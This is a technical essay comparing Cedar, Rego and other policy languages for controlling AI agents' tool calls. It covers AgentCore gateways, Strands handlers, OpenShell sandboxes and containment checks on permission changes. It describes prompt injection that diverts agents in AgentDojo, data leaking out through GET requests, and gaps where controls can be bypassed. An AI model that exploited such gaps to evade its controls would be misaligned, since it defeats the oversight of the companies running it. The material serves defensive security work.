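Rego comes from the tradition of Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. Cutler and colleagues note that it has no built-in concept of allow or deny. Authors choose their own names for results and decide how to combine them. The shop's policy could look like this:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  permitted
  not forbidden
}

permitted if {
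  input.action == "IssueRefund"
  "support-agents" in input.agent.teams
  input.amount > 0
  input.amount <= 100
  input.order.customer == input.customer
}

forbidden if {
  input.action == "IssueRefund"
  input.order.disputed
}
```

Every line inside a pair of curly brackets has to hold. The `allow` rule reproduces Cedar's decision procedure, but only because this author wrote it that way. Rego treats several rules with the same name as alternatives, so a colleague could add this one to the package:

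```
allow if input.agent.name == "helper-7"
```

Helper-7 can now refund any amount on any order, including disputed ones. In Cedar, a careless permit could also lift the $100 limit, but it couldn't override the dispute rule.

The Rego policy also allows the payout on order 1003, with less warning than Cedar gives. When the order has no "disputed" field, `forbidden` has no value, `not forbidden` is true, and the engine returns true without reporting an error. Adding `input.order.disputed == false` to the `permitted` rule fixes this.

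Rego lets policy authors define their own functions, loop over lists and design their own way of resolving conflicts. *ALFA 2.0* (Brossard, Clymer and Dimitrakos, 2024) describes this breadth as both OPA's strength and its drawback. Cutler and colleagues add that a Rego policy's running time can be hard to predict. It typically grows polynomially with input size but can grow exponentially in the worst case, and small changes to a policy can change it by a surprising amount.

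Cutler and colleagues also expect an analyzer for Rego to be difficult to build, because no procedure can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. That result concerns programs whose rules can refer to themselves, which Rego's compiler rejects, so it doesn't establish whether Rego policies can be analyzed exactly. However, Rego policies can multiply two inputs of unlimited size, so the arithmetic problem in XACML applies to Rego too. An exact analyzer could still exist for a restricted part of either language.

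### Speed

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar's speed with Rego's and with that of OpenFGA, an open-source system modeled on Zanzibar, which Google uses to manage permissions for its cloud products. Systems of this kind store relationships, such as "Dana owns this folder", and derive permissions from them. This is part of an OpenFGA model for shared documents:

```
type doc
  relations
    define owner: [user]
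    define parent: [folder]
    define can_write: owner or owner from parent
```

In Zanzibar, a rule can let a user write to a document if they own it or the folder that contains it. Such rules work well for document sharing, but Cutler and colleagues report that Zanzibar doesn't support rules about attributes such as an amount, so it is poorly suited to refund limits.

The benchmark used TinyTodo and the models of Google Drive and GitHub permissions. For each data size, the researchers generated 200 random datasets and sent 500 random requests to each. They held all policies and data in memory and timed only the decision, not loading or network traffic. They checked that the three engines agreed on every request. The table shows how many times faster Cedar was, based on median times averaged over the data sizes.

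| Application | Compared with OpenFGA | Compared with Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive model | 28.7 | 60.4 |
| GitHub model | 34.4 | 80.8 |
| TinyTodo | 35.2 | 42.8 |

Cedar also slowed down least as the data grew. These are times for the Google Drive model, in microseconds, with 5 and then 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders:

| Engine | Median with 5 | Median with 50 | 99th percentile with 50 |
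|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | under 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 | 1,933 |

Cedar's makers ran this test, and some of its choices favored Cedar. OpenFGA's developers told them that its in-memory store is mainly for debugging and isn't optimized. The Rego policies traced chains of groups again for each request, whereas Cedar receives a complete list of each entity's ancestors, as Torlak explains in a presentation on the language. The benchmark didn't time the preparation of entity data, so it probably excluded the time needed to compile those lists. The researchers acknowledge that Rego handles growing data much better when the application compiles the lists for it too, though part of the authorization logic is then outside the policies.

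Cedar became much slower when the researchers granted permissions through templates, which created a separate policy for each grant. Policy slicing made the template version 10 to 18 times faster on average, leaving it about 18% faster than the version without templates for GitHub but 94% slower for Google Drive.

The test used Cedar 3.0.1 and Rego 0.61.0, so the exact ratios are out of date. Teleport's *Security Policy Evaluation Framework* is a later benchmark that covers vulnerabilities and correctness as well as speed. It isn't neutral either, because Teleport included its own system, Teleport ACD, alongside Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA.

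A factor of 40 could matter for a busy website that checks permissions many times per page. It matters much less for an AI agent, because even Rego's 99th-percentile time in the table is about two milliseconds, and a language model usually takes far longer than that to write a tool call.

### Readability and safety against mistakes

Cutler and colleagues conclude that Cedar's policies are at least as readable as those of OpenFGA and Rego, though they call this judgment subjective. Their criticism of XACML's syntax is fair for XML but much weaker for ALFA, whose refund policy is about as long as Cedar's. Even in ALFA, it is hard to work out how several layers of combining algorithms interact. Rego's refund policy is also short, but a reader has to find the `allow` rules and work out the author's scheme before knowing what the other rules do.

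In 2024, AWS hired the security company Trail of Bits to compare policy languages, according to Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*. The goal was to identify threats that apply to policy languages broadly, and the language features that reduce them. According to a forum post, *Comparative Assessment via Threat Model*, Trail of Bits described a generic system that uses a policy language, listed the threats to that system, and assessed how well Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA mitigate each one.

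This approach is more systematic than comparing code samples by eye, and it suits questions such as whether a language denies by default. It doesn't measure how well people understand policies, which researchers could test by giving people the same rules in each language and asking which requests the rules allow. Order 1003 would be a good test case.

### Reasons to choose XACML or Rego

XACML has the strongest standing as a standard. ITU (2013), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, adopted a technically equivalent text as Recommendation X.1144, so a company can require XACML in a contract without tying itself to one supplier. Axiomatics donated ALFA to OASIS in 2014, but it never became an OASIS standard. Brossard and colleagues then proposed a version independent of XACML to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. Their draft expired in January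 2025, and the task force declined a request for a meeting about it.

OASIS is now separating XACML's ideas from XML. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a committee draft from February, defines the same kind of policies without fixing a file format, so versions in JSON and other formats can follow. It merges policies and policy sets into one kind of object, which should make the language easier to learn. But it still allows custom functions and combining algorithms, so exact analysis will remain difficult.

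Rego's main attraction is that policy authors can write whatever logic they need. If a refund limit depends on a customer's last ten purchases, a Rego policy can go through the purchases and calculate the limit. With Cedar, the application has to do that calculation. A solver can't check it along with the policies, so a proof about the policies doesn't cover it.

Styra, the company behind OPA, also criticizes Cedar in *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar* because its only official library is in Rust. The Go engine and CedarJava make this less of an obstacle, but their security flaws showed that code outside the Rust engine hasn't always had the same checks.

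Existing policies are another reason to stay with XACML or Rego. A company with years of XACML policies would have to rewrite them for Cedar, and its developers would have to rebuild any obligations or custom functions in each application.

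## How an agent's tool call becomes a permission request

Whatever language a company uses for its policies, other software has to describe each request to the engine. For an AI agent, that software converts a language model's tool call into a principal, an action, a resource and a context. Policies can use only the information that the software passes to the engine. The shop's refund permit compares an order's customer with the customer being served, so it can't work if the request contains nothing about the order except its number.

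AWS's AgentCore turns tool calls into permission requests in a gateway between the agent and its tools, while the Strands Agents framework does so inside the agent's own program. NVIDIA's OpenShell checks file access and network connections for the whole process in which the agent runs, instead of checking tool calls.

### One refund through the AgentCore gateway

AWS opened a preview of Policy in AgentCore on December 2, 2025, with the announcement *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*. The full release followed on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An administrator stores Cedar policies in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway. The gateway then refuses any tool call that no policy permits.

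AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a refund of $450. The gateway receives a token that identifies the caller, along with the model's tool call. In shortened form, they contain:

```
token       sub:       "user-123"
            username:  "refund-agent"
            role:      "admin"

tool call   name:      "RefundTool__process_refund"
            arguments: orderId = "12345"
                       amount  = 450
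```

The token is a JSON Web Token, a record that an identity provider signs when a person or program logs in. Its entries are called claims. The gateway validates the token first, and nobody can alter a claim without invalidating the signature. It then builds a Cedar request, shown here with shortened names:

```
principal: OAuthUser::"user-123"
           tags: username, role
action:    Action::"RefundTool__process_refund"
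resource:  Gateway::"refund-gateway"
context:   { input: { orderId: "12345", amount: 450 } }
```

The "sub" claim becomes the principal's identifier. The claims also become tags, which are named values that a policy can look up on an entity. AWS's example policy lets the user "refund-agent" issue refunds below $500, so the engine returns allow and the gateway passes the call to the refund tool. If the model had asked for $500, no permit would have applied and the tool would not have run.

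The shop could write its own limit like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"..."
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

The policy restricts the amount to acceptable values because it comes from the model, while the role comes from the token, so the model can't invent it. AWS emphasizes this difference, and checking where each field in a policy comes from is a good habit.

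The gateway also uses the policies when an agent requests the list of tools. Cedar can evaluate a policy while some values are still unknown, a technique called partial evaluation. If the policies would deny a call whatever its arguments, the gateway leaves the tool off the list. A caller with the "support" role sees the refund tool because the decision depends on the amount, but a caller with the "warehouse" role, who would always be denied, doesn't. This makes the model less likely to waste a step on a call that would fail. The gateway still checks every call, so the protection doesn't depend on hiding tools.

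A badly configured gateway tends to block calls it should allow. According to AWS, a gateway that lacks permission to query its policy engine denies all tool calls, even those that a policy permits.

### From a tool's description to a schema

AgentCore generates the Cedar schema automatically. Every MCP tool comes with a description of its inputs, and AWS's *Schema constraints* explains how these become Cedar types:

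| Type in the tool's description | Cedar type |
|---|---|
| string | String |
| integer | Long |
| boolean | Bool |
| number | Decimal |

Each tool becomes an action, and its inputs become fields of `context.input`. For the refund tool, the result looks roughly like this:

```
action "RefundTool__process_refund" in [CallTool]
appliesTo {
  principal: [OAuthUser],
  resource:  [Gateway],
  context:   { input: { orderId: String, amount: Long } }
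};
```

The validator can now reject a policy that misspells the tool's name or compares the amount with text. All tools belong to the action group CallTool, so a single forbid policy can cover them all.

The developer's description of a tool affects how people write policies for it. If the description declares the amount as a "number", the policy author has to write `context.input.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("100.0"))` instead of using `<=`. Any minimum the description sets for a number is lost, so the policy needs its own check to stop a refund of minus $50.

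The bigger loss concerns the resource, which in AgentCore is always the gateway. Policy writers can't define their own entity types, and the order is only a string among the arguments, so `resource.customer` and `resource.disputed` have nothing to refer to. The $100 limit carries over to AgentCore, but the checks on who owns the order and whether its payment is in dispute do not.

By default, nobody can use a tool until a policy permits it. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, includes an example without this protection, an agent that answers questions about insurance claims. One policy permits every action at the gateway, and a forbid policy stops policyholders from calling the tool that summarizes all claims. This is quick to write, but every authenticated user can call any tool the insurer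 adds later until somebody writes another forbid policy.

### Facts that the request leaves out

A company can add its own code, called an interceptor, before or after each tool call. The gateway runs the request interceptor before it evaluates the policies, so the interceptor can look up information and add it to the call's arguments. In the insurance example, users in the EU may see totals but not individual claims. Cedar can't query the database that records each user's location, so the interceptor looks up the location and writes it into an argument called "geography", which a forbid policy then checks.

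To restore its missing checks, the shop could have an interceptor use the order number to look up the order's customer and dispute status, which the policy would read from `context.input`. The schema contains only the inputs that the tool declares, so the refund tool would have to declare these fields too. The model might then fill them in, so the interceptor would have to overwrite them on every call.

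The policy also has to handle failed lookups. In the insurance example, a user who can't be found gets the location "UNKNOWN". A forbid that tests only for "EU" wouldn't apply to that user, but one that blocks everyone except users in approved locations would.

Interceptors are ordinary programs, so Cedar's proofs don't cover them. They are slower than a policy, and changing one means deploying new code. An administrator can add a forbid policy that takes effect immediately, so policies are better for stopping an agent in an emergency.

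### Logging and enforcing

A policy engine in AgentCore has two modes. In ENFORCE mode, the gateway acts on each of the engine's decisions. In LOG_ONLY mode, the engine still evaluates the policies and records its decisions, but the gateway allows every call. The reposted AWS article recommends starting with LOG_ONLY to confirm that the policies behave as expected.

The log helps reveal policies that are too strict. If the shop's staff routinely approve $120 refunds, a week of logs will show how many a $100 limit would refuse. The log is much less useful for finding policies that are too loose, because ordinary traffic seldom includes what a manipulated agent would attempt. The gateway also gives no protection while the engine is only logging, so a shop that has just connected a refund tool should probably keep some other limit in place until it switches to enforcement.

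### A check inside the agent's program

Strands Agents, an open-source framework for building agents, includes a Cedar handler that runs in the agent's own program just before each tool. The tool's name becomes the action and its arguments become `context.input`, much as in AgentCore. The resource is again a fixed entity. However, the developer can supply a function that adds facts to a separate record, `context.session`. The shop could have this function look up the order and then write:

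```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 100 &&
  context.session.orderCustomer
    == context.session.customer &&
  !context.session.disputed
};
```

This restores all of the shop's conditions. It is also easier to audit than the AgentCore version, since a reader can tell that the model wrote everything under "input" and the application wrote everything under "session".

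The Strands handler treats errors more cautiously than Cedar does. When a policy produces an error, Cedar skips that policy, as it did with the imported order 1003, while the handler refuses the tool call. If one of the developer's own functions fails, the agent stops with an error message by default, but a setting called "proceed" lets the tool run even though the program failed to identify the user.

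Jinno (2026), in *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, recommends setting this to "deny". Jinno also notes that if the developer supplies no function to identify users, the handler treats everyone as the same anonymous user. In one trial, Jinno asked an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 to search for a quarterly report and delete record 42, under a policy that permitted only searching. The search ran, but the handler refused the deletion before any of the tool's code started, and the model told the user that a Cedar policy had denied access.

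Strands Agents runs handlers in the order the developer registers them, and some handlers can rewrite a tool's arguments. If one of these runs after the Cedar handler, the tool may receive different arguments from the ones Cedar approved. The Cedar handler should therefore run after any handler that can rewrite arguments.

Because the handler is inside the program, it covers local tools that don't use a network, such as a function that edits a file. But every development team has to install it and load the right policies. A gateway applies one set of policies to all the agents that use it, including those whose developers didn't consider permissions. Jinno suggests using both where possible, which seems right for anything that moves money.

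### Limits around the whole process

Some agents write and run their own programs, and it is hard to tell from a list of approved tools what those programs will do. OpenShell addresses this by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. NVIDIA contributed OpenShell to the CNCF, which accepted it as an entry-level project on November 10, 2026 (CNCF, 2026).

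OpenShell's policies are YAML files. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes their sections on files and processes, which are fixed once the sandbox is created, and a section on the network, which administrators can change while the agent is working. The file section lists the directories the agent may read and those it may also write to. OpenShell rejects overly broad entries, such as permission to write to the entire disk.

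Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, enforces the file rules, so they apply to any program the agent starts, whether or not it came from an approved tool. An administrator can require Landlock or request it on a "best effort" basis. The "best effort" setting may leave the agent with weaker protection on a computer where Landlock doesn't work.

When OpenShell blocks a connection, its log records the host, the port, the program responsible and the reason. NVIDIA recommends starting with a policy, watching what it blocks and adjusting the network rules. This protects the company from the start, whereas AgentCore's LOG_ONLY mode avoids interrupting the agent's work. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell also has a router that keeps sensitive material with models on the user's machine and sends requests to outside models only when the policy allows it.

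Raman announced OpenShell's adoption of Cedar on November 9 and showed the same network policy in YAML and in Cedar. Switching from YAML to Cedar doesn't affect what a sandbox can observe. The table compares the three placements.

| Placement | What the check can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore gateway | The caller's validated identity, the tool and its arguments | Local tools and connections that don't use the gateway |
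| Strands handler | Every tool call in one agent, with facts from the application | What a tool's code does once it starts |
| OpenShell sandbox | Files, processes and network connections | Whose order a refund concerns, when the payment service is a permitted host |

A company can combine them. For the shop, the gateway or the handler would limit the size of refunds, and a sandbox would keep the agent from reaching the payment service by any other route.

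### The user, the agent and delegation

A Cedar request has one principal, but an agent's tool call usually involves at least two parties, the agent and the person it is working for. In AgentCore, the principal is whoever the token identifies. If that is an employee, the policies can apply the employee's permissions but may be unable to distinguish between agents acting for them. If it is the agent, as with "refund-agent" in AWS's example, the policies can't distinguish between the agent's users. A gateway that uses AWS credentials instead of tokens identifies the caller by an AWS identifier, with no tags, so policies can only match patterns in that identifier.

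For an assistant that works on an employee's behalf, the sensible rule is that it may do only what both parties may do:

```
allowed(agent for user) = allowed(user) ∩ allowed(agent)
```

In Cedar, one way to get this is to make the user the principal, write permits for what users may do, and limit the agents with forbids. With Strands, the developer's function could add the agent's name to the session record:

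```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) unless {
  context.session.agent == "support-agent"
};
```

An employee without a permit for refunds can't get one by using the support agent, since a forbid never grants anything. An employee who has the permit still can't use it through the company's calendar agent. Another way to apply both the user's and the agent's limits is to send the engine two requests, one with the user as principal and one with the agent, and run the tool only if the engine allows both.

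The rule doesn't fit the shop's helper-7. Dana, the customer, has no right to issue herself a refund, so limiting the agent to Dana's permissions would stop it from doing its job. Helper-7 serves Dana but acts for the shop, so it should be the principal, with Dana in the context, as in the shop's original policies. A company has to decide which of these relationships each agent has before writing any policies, since Cedar can't determine this.

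The simplest way to pass a user's identity to other services, which the reposted AWS article calls impersonation, is to forward the user's token unchanged to every service the agent uses. Each service then receives all of the user's permissions, and a compromised service could use the token elsewhere. Security engineers call the underlying weakness the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who shouldn't have it.

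Alternatively, the agent can act on the user's behalf with narrower credentials. In the insurance example, the interceptor reads the user's group from the token, finds the matching role in a database, and obtains temporary credentials limited to that role. The claims service receives these credentials instead of the token, along with the user's identity for the audit record. The example places the credentials among the tool's arguments, so a company copying it should keep them out of its logs.

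Chains of agents make this harder. Suppose a planning agent asks a finance agent to issue a refund. If the finance agent uses its own identity, the gateway can't identify the user who started the work, and the planning agent in effect gains the finance agent's permissions. Each agent in the chain should have no more authority than the one before it, but the engine evaluates one request at a time, so it can check this only if the request includes trustworthy information about the whole chain.

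AgentCore supplies some of this information through a workload access token, which links the calls in a session so that rules can refer to what the agent has already done. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that AgentCore components forward this token automatically within one AWS account and region. If a call passes through a company's own servers, the company has to write code to forward the token. AWS also shows how to put an employee's department into the login token and mark it to carry over when later steps obtain new credentials, so that a policy about the finance department can still work after the request has passed through three agents.

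### Where the arguments say too little

A limit on refunds works well because the relevant argument is a number. The insurance agent's `text_to_sql` tool is much harder to control because a policy can only treat a SQL database query or a question as a string. A policy could use Cedar's `like` operator to refuse any text containing "delete", but this would also refuse a harmless question about deleted claims. It couldn't be used to determine which customers' records a query would return.

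The insurer handles this in the database. A service called Lake Formation filters the rows and columns according to the temporary credentials, so even a broad query returns only what the user may see. The gateway controls who may use the tool, and the database limits what the tool can reach. This division is better than trying to interpret code with text patterns.

A policy can use a content filter to check ordinary prose. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a rule that refuses a prompt if a filter's confidence that it contains violence is above 0.2. The rule needs a condition from Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar. The comparison with 0.2 is exact, but a model estimates the score, so the rule can't guarantee that every violent prompt is refused.

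The action in that example is a call that starts an entire agent, with the prompt as its input. A request to summarize a document and a request to cancel an order would therefore be the same action to the engine. Any tool that does many things has this problem, including one that runs whatever command it receives. The best remedy is to split the tool into narrower ones, such as `read_order` and `issue_refund`, so that policies can distinguish requests by tool name and arguments. The drawback is that the model has more tools to choose from, though the gateway's filtering helps keep the list short.

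In other cases, nobody knows the resource until the tool has run. A search for "all open claims" names no particular claim, and the engine has to allow or deny it before the results exist. An AgentCore policy can check the output of earlier calls in a session, but it can check the current call's output only through a content filter. A response interceptor can remove sensitive records before they reach the agent, or the database can leave them out of the results. Filtering the response doesn't help with a tool that makes changes, because a tool that cancels "all duplicate orders" has already cancelled them before it replies.

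Finally, the gateway can't control calls that the agent makes directly to a tool. AWS describes how to set an agent's runtime to refuse calls from anywhere except the gateway. Tools need the same restriction, so the payment service should accept only refund requests made with the gateway's credentials, and the agent should never hold its own credentials for that service.

### Measured effects on attacks and useful work

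Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of control in *Progent*, a system with its own JSON-based policy language. Like the Strands handler, Progent checks each tool call's name and arguments against a set of rules before the tool runs. One of their tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks with tools for email, banking, travel and office work. Attackers plant instructions in the data that the tools return, trying to divert the agent to a different goal, such as sending money to a stranger.

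The benchmark measures how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task. Both figures are needed because a system that refused every call would stop every attack but also block the user's task. Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success to zero on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, while the agents remained about as useful and as fast as before.

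This is strong evidence that restricting tool calls can work. The main reason is that the planted instructions usually need a tool or an argument that the user's task doesn't, so a narrow policy can block them without interfering with that task. This should hold for Cedar too, since it can express the same kind of rule about tool names and arguments.

However, most companies should probably expect a worse result. A benchmark has a known set of tasks, so people can write policies that fit them closely. The shop has to write one policy loose enough for every customer who might contact it. An attacker whose goal needs only permitted calls, such as an undeserved $90 refund, would still succeed.

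Jinno's trials with Cedar are much smaller and involved no attacker. In one, a policy limited how many emails the agent could send, and the handler allowed emails to the first two recipients but refused the third. The trials show that the handler enforces its policies on a real agent, but not how many attacks a realistic set of Cedar policies would stop or how much useful work the policies would block. A fair test would run the same agent on the same attacks with and without the policies, and the people writing the policies would know the company's rules but not the test's tasks.

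## Checking a change to an agent's permissions before it takes effect

An agent's permissions often change. A coding agent that starts by reading bug reports may soon need to download a package, post a comment or open another team's files. If its policies don't permit the new step, it stops and asks for more access. Whoever approves the request usually does so by changing a policy, and the change applies to every later request as well.

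### Why people approve too much

Many companies have a person check an agent's important decisions. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation because the agents are constantly waiting. Reviewers also face pressure to answer quickly while an agent waits. According to Brenner Axiom's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found that developers facing many requests "simply approve potentially risky actions without reviewing them". Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that people who approve every action eventually miss things.

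These are observations by people in the field and don't show how often reviewers make mistakes, but even a low rate adds up. In Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, applies this argument to agents. If an agent errs in 0.1% of steps, he says, it has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. The exact figure is slightly higher:

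```
0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37
```

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error spoils the result. The second assumption is too strict for much of an agent's work, since agents can notice and correct their mistakes. It fits permissions better, because a grant that is too broad stays in force until someone removes it.

Careful reading doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from AWS, a shop's policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Somebody then adds a second condition to the exception:

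```
unless {
  context.input.productTypes
    .containsAny(["limited_edition"]) &&
  context.input.orderQuantity > 200
};
```

The extra condition allows more discounts, even though it looks like a restriction. The exception now covers only orders above 200 items, so an order for 73 limited-edition items gets the discount. Cedar Analysis, AWS's program for comparing policy sets, reports that the new version is more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds.

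### Comparing the change with an outer limit

A report that a change is "more permissive" doesn't settle whether the extra access is acceptable. For that, the company needs an outer limit, which is a policy set describing the most that the agent may ever do. Let *N* be the complete policy set after the proposed change and *L* the outer limit. The question for the solver is whether such a request exists:

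```
∃x :  N allows x  ∧  ¬(L allows x)
```

As in the containment check from the refund example, the solver looks for a request that the new policies allow and the outer limit does not. If no such request exists, the change is within the limit, and software can apply it without human review. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample for a reviewer to consider.

The comparison has to use the complete policy set because policies affect one another. Deleting a forbid can widen access even though it adds no permit. A new permit may look too broad but be harmless because an existing forbid blocks the excess access. If the current policies are within the limit, a change that only adds forbids always passes.

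### From reading a site to writing to it

Suppose an agent called coder-3 reads bug reports on a company's issue tracker. A proxy intercepts its web requests and sends the method and path of each one to a Cedar engine. The method GET normally fetches data, while POST normally sends it. The agent's current policy allows only GET:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"coder-3",
  action == Action::"HttpRequest",
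  resource == Host::"tracker.example"
) when {
  context.method == "GET"
};
```

The agent asks for permission to comment on bug reports. A developer proposes this condition instead:

```
when {
  context.method == "GET" || context.method == "POST"
};
```

The security team has already written the outer limit for coding agents. They may read anything on the tracker, but the only thing they may write is comments:

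```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"HttpRequest",
  resource == Host::"tracker.example"
) when {
  context.method == "GET" ||
  (context.method == "POST" &&
   context.path like "/issues/*/comments")
};
```

The solver looks for a method and a path that satisfy the developer's condition and break the security team's:

```
method = "GET" or method = "POST"

not ( method = "GET" or
      (method = "POST" and
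       path matches "/issues/*/comments") )
```

A GET request can't satisfy the second formula, so the method has to be POST and the path has to be outside the pattern. The solver might return this request:

```
principal: Agent::"coder-3"
action:    Action::"HttpRequest"
resource:  Host::"tracker.example"
context:   { method: "POST", path: "/members" }
```

The solver picks the path arbitrarily, but the reviewer can still see that the agent asked to write comments and that the new policy would also let it do something else, such as add a member to the project. The developer adds the path test to the permit and reruns the check. The solver finds no request outside the limit, so the change takes effect without a review.

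The table shows how four possible changes compare with the current policy and with the limit.

| The agent may | Compared with the current policy | Within the limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read bug reports only | Less permissive | Yes | Takes effect |
| Read everything and post comments | More permissive | Yes | Takes effect |
| Post comments but not read | Incomparable | Yes | Takes effect |
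| Read and write anywhere on the site | More permissive | No | A reviewer decides |

If the company compared each change only with the current policy, a reviewer would also have to look at the middle two changes. Without a fixed limit, the company would also have no protection against drift, in which a series of small increases, each reasonable by itself, eventually gives an agent far more access than anyone would have approved at once.

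The company could instead load the limit into the engine as a forbid policy covering everything outside it. This would protect every request, including those made under policies that nobody checked. But the forbid would block the excess access granted by the developer's broad permit, so the permit would pass the containment check and nobody would learn that it was too broad. Cedar also skips a forbid that produces an error. It therefore makes sense to use both methods and to leave this forbid out of the policy set during the check.

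### The precedent in cloud permissions

AWS has made comparisons like this for years on the policies that control access to its cloud services. In 2018, John Backes and colleagues at AWS described Zelkova, which checks whether one policy allows anything that another does not. A customer can write a requirement as a policy and compare the real policy with it. AWS was running Zelkova many millions of times a day then, and now runs it a billion times a day. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every such comparison, but this volume suggests that real policies are usually much easier than the worst case.

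Zelkova is the system behind AWS's IAM Access Analyzer. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Access Analyzer uses automated reasoning to determine who can access a customer's resources, and that S3 Block Public Access uses it to check whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. The customer chooses an account or organization to trust, and Access Analyzer reports any access from outside it. Since 2023, customers have also been able to compare a changed policy with a reference policy before deploying the change. The check fails if the changed policy allows anything the reference policy does not.

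This precedent shows that containment checks can run on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence that they will work well for agents, because the question about storage buckets is unusually simple. Almost no company wants strangers to read its private files, so AWS can run the same check for every customer. The right limit for a coding agent depends on the company and the task, so someone has to write it to fit them.

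Cedar's containment check avoids the false alarms that Zelkova can raise, provided the schema describes the data correctly. This matters because a reviewer who sees many false alarms may start approving changes without reading them.

### How AWS and NVIDIA check policies for agents

AgentCore uses Cedar Analysis to look for logical errors in its Cedar policies. It checks individual policies when people generate them from plain language, and the whole set when someone attaches policies to a gateway. The table gives AWS's examples of errors the analysis can find.

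| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Too broad | A permit allows a discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100. |
| Too narrow | A permit allows a refund only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum. |
| Without effect | A permit allows Gold customers refunds below $100, but a forbid blocks their refunds below $500. |

If the check on the whole set finds an error, AgentCore rejects the change and returns a description of the problem. The check might reject a policy that an administrator adds to stop an agent in an emergency, because a forbid that blocks every refund also leaves the refund permit without effect. The company should find out in advance whether AgentCore would reject such a policy.

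These checks are easy to use because they don't need an outer limit, but they find only extreme faults. The mistaken $10,000 refund limit that gets past the validator would also pass these checks, because it allows some requests and denies others. The company can find that mistake by using Cedar's open-source tools to compare the policies with an outer limit before sending them to AgentCore.

NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox includes a policy prover, which the company says is meant to verify the permissions a policy grants. It checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether an agent that should only read can also write. Both checks have the same form as the containment question, with "no data leaves" or "no writes" as the limit.

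Checking whether a permission change lets an agent send or modify data takes more than looking for the word "POST". An agent can send data out with a GET request by putting it in the web address, as in `/search?q=` followed by a customer's phone number. GraphQL, a common format for requesting data over the web, usually uses POST for both reading and writing. OpenShell's supervisor, the component that checks outgoing requests, can distinguish reads from writes in HTTP, GraphQL and MCP traffic, but only where an administrator has configured this. One rule might therefore limit an agent to reading from a site while another allows an unrestricted connection to the same site. A prover that checks both rules together can find this, but a person reading them one at a time may miss it. OpenShell's recent move from YAML to Cedar should also make proposed changes easier to check, because Cedar's tools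 can compare the old and new policies exactly.

On December 1, 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that combines several of these checks. It drafts policies from a company's documents and uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules. According to Pogorelec, it also identifies paths to resources outside the agent's approved access and shows a team which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block. Greenlight deploys approved policies to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. The rules it sends to the gateway are presumably in Cedar or its extension, Dogwood.

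Replaying recorded calls is a good way to find a change that is too strict. If a proposed forbid would have blocked 40 of last week's successful calls, the team can check whether the agent needs those calls. The replay is much less informative about a change that grants more access, because such a change blocks nothing. In the tracker example, coder-3 has never successfully posted anything, so the list of blocked calls would be empty for both the safe version of the new permit and the one that allows writing anywhere. Replaying calls the gateway refused would help more, because it would show which of them the new policy would allow. But the replay covers only what the agent has already tried, so the team still needs the solver to check the rest.

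In the Chinese-language press release *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, AWS promises that agents will always stay within their boundaries. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted by CBINEWS, praises AWS's documentation for being more careful. The proofs assume that each tool correctly reports what it did, so they don't cover a faulty identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule about one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling. The permissions check applies to the agent and gateway that the company names, and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach a different gateway. Greenlight also leaves some questions unanswered because it considers the possible orders in which an agent could call its tools. This is a harder problem than Cedar's containment question, which can always be answered in principle.

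A company needs a new proof whenever it changes its policies or tools, so Wheatley's report that companies will have to test each rule only once holds only until the next change.

### Who sets the outer limit

A containment check gives no protection if the person proposing a change can also edit the limit. The developer in the tracker example could make the broad permit pass by editing one line of the security team's policy. The company should therefore keep the limit where neither the agent nor its developers can edit it, and require separate approval to change it.

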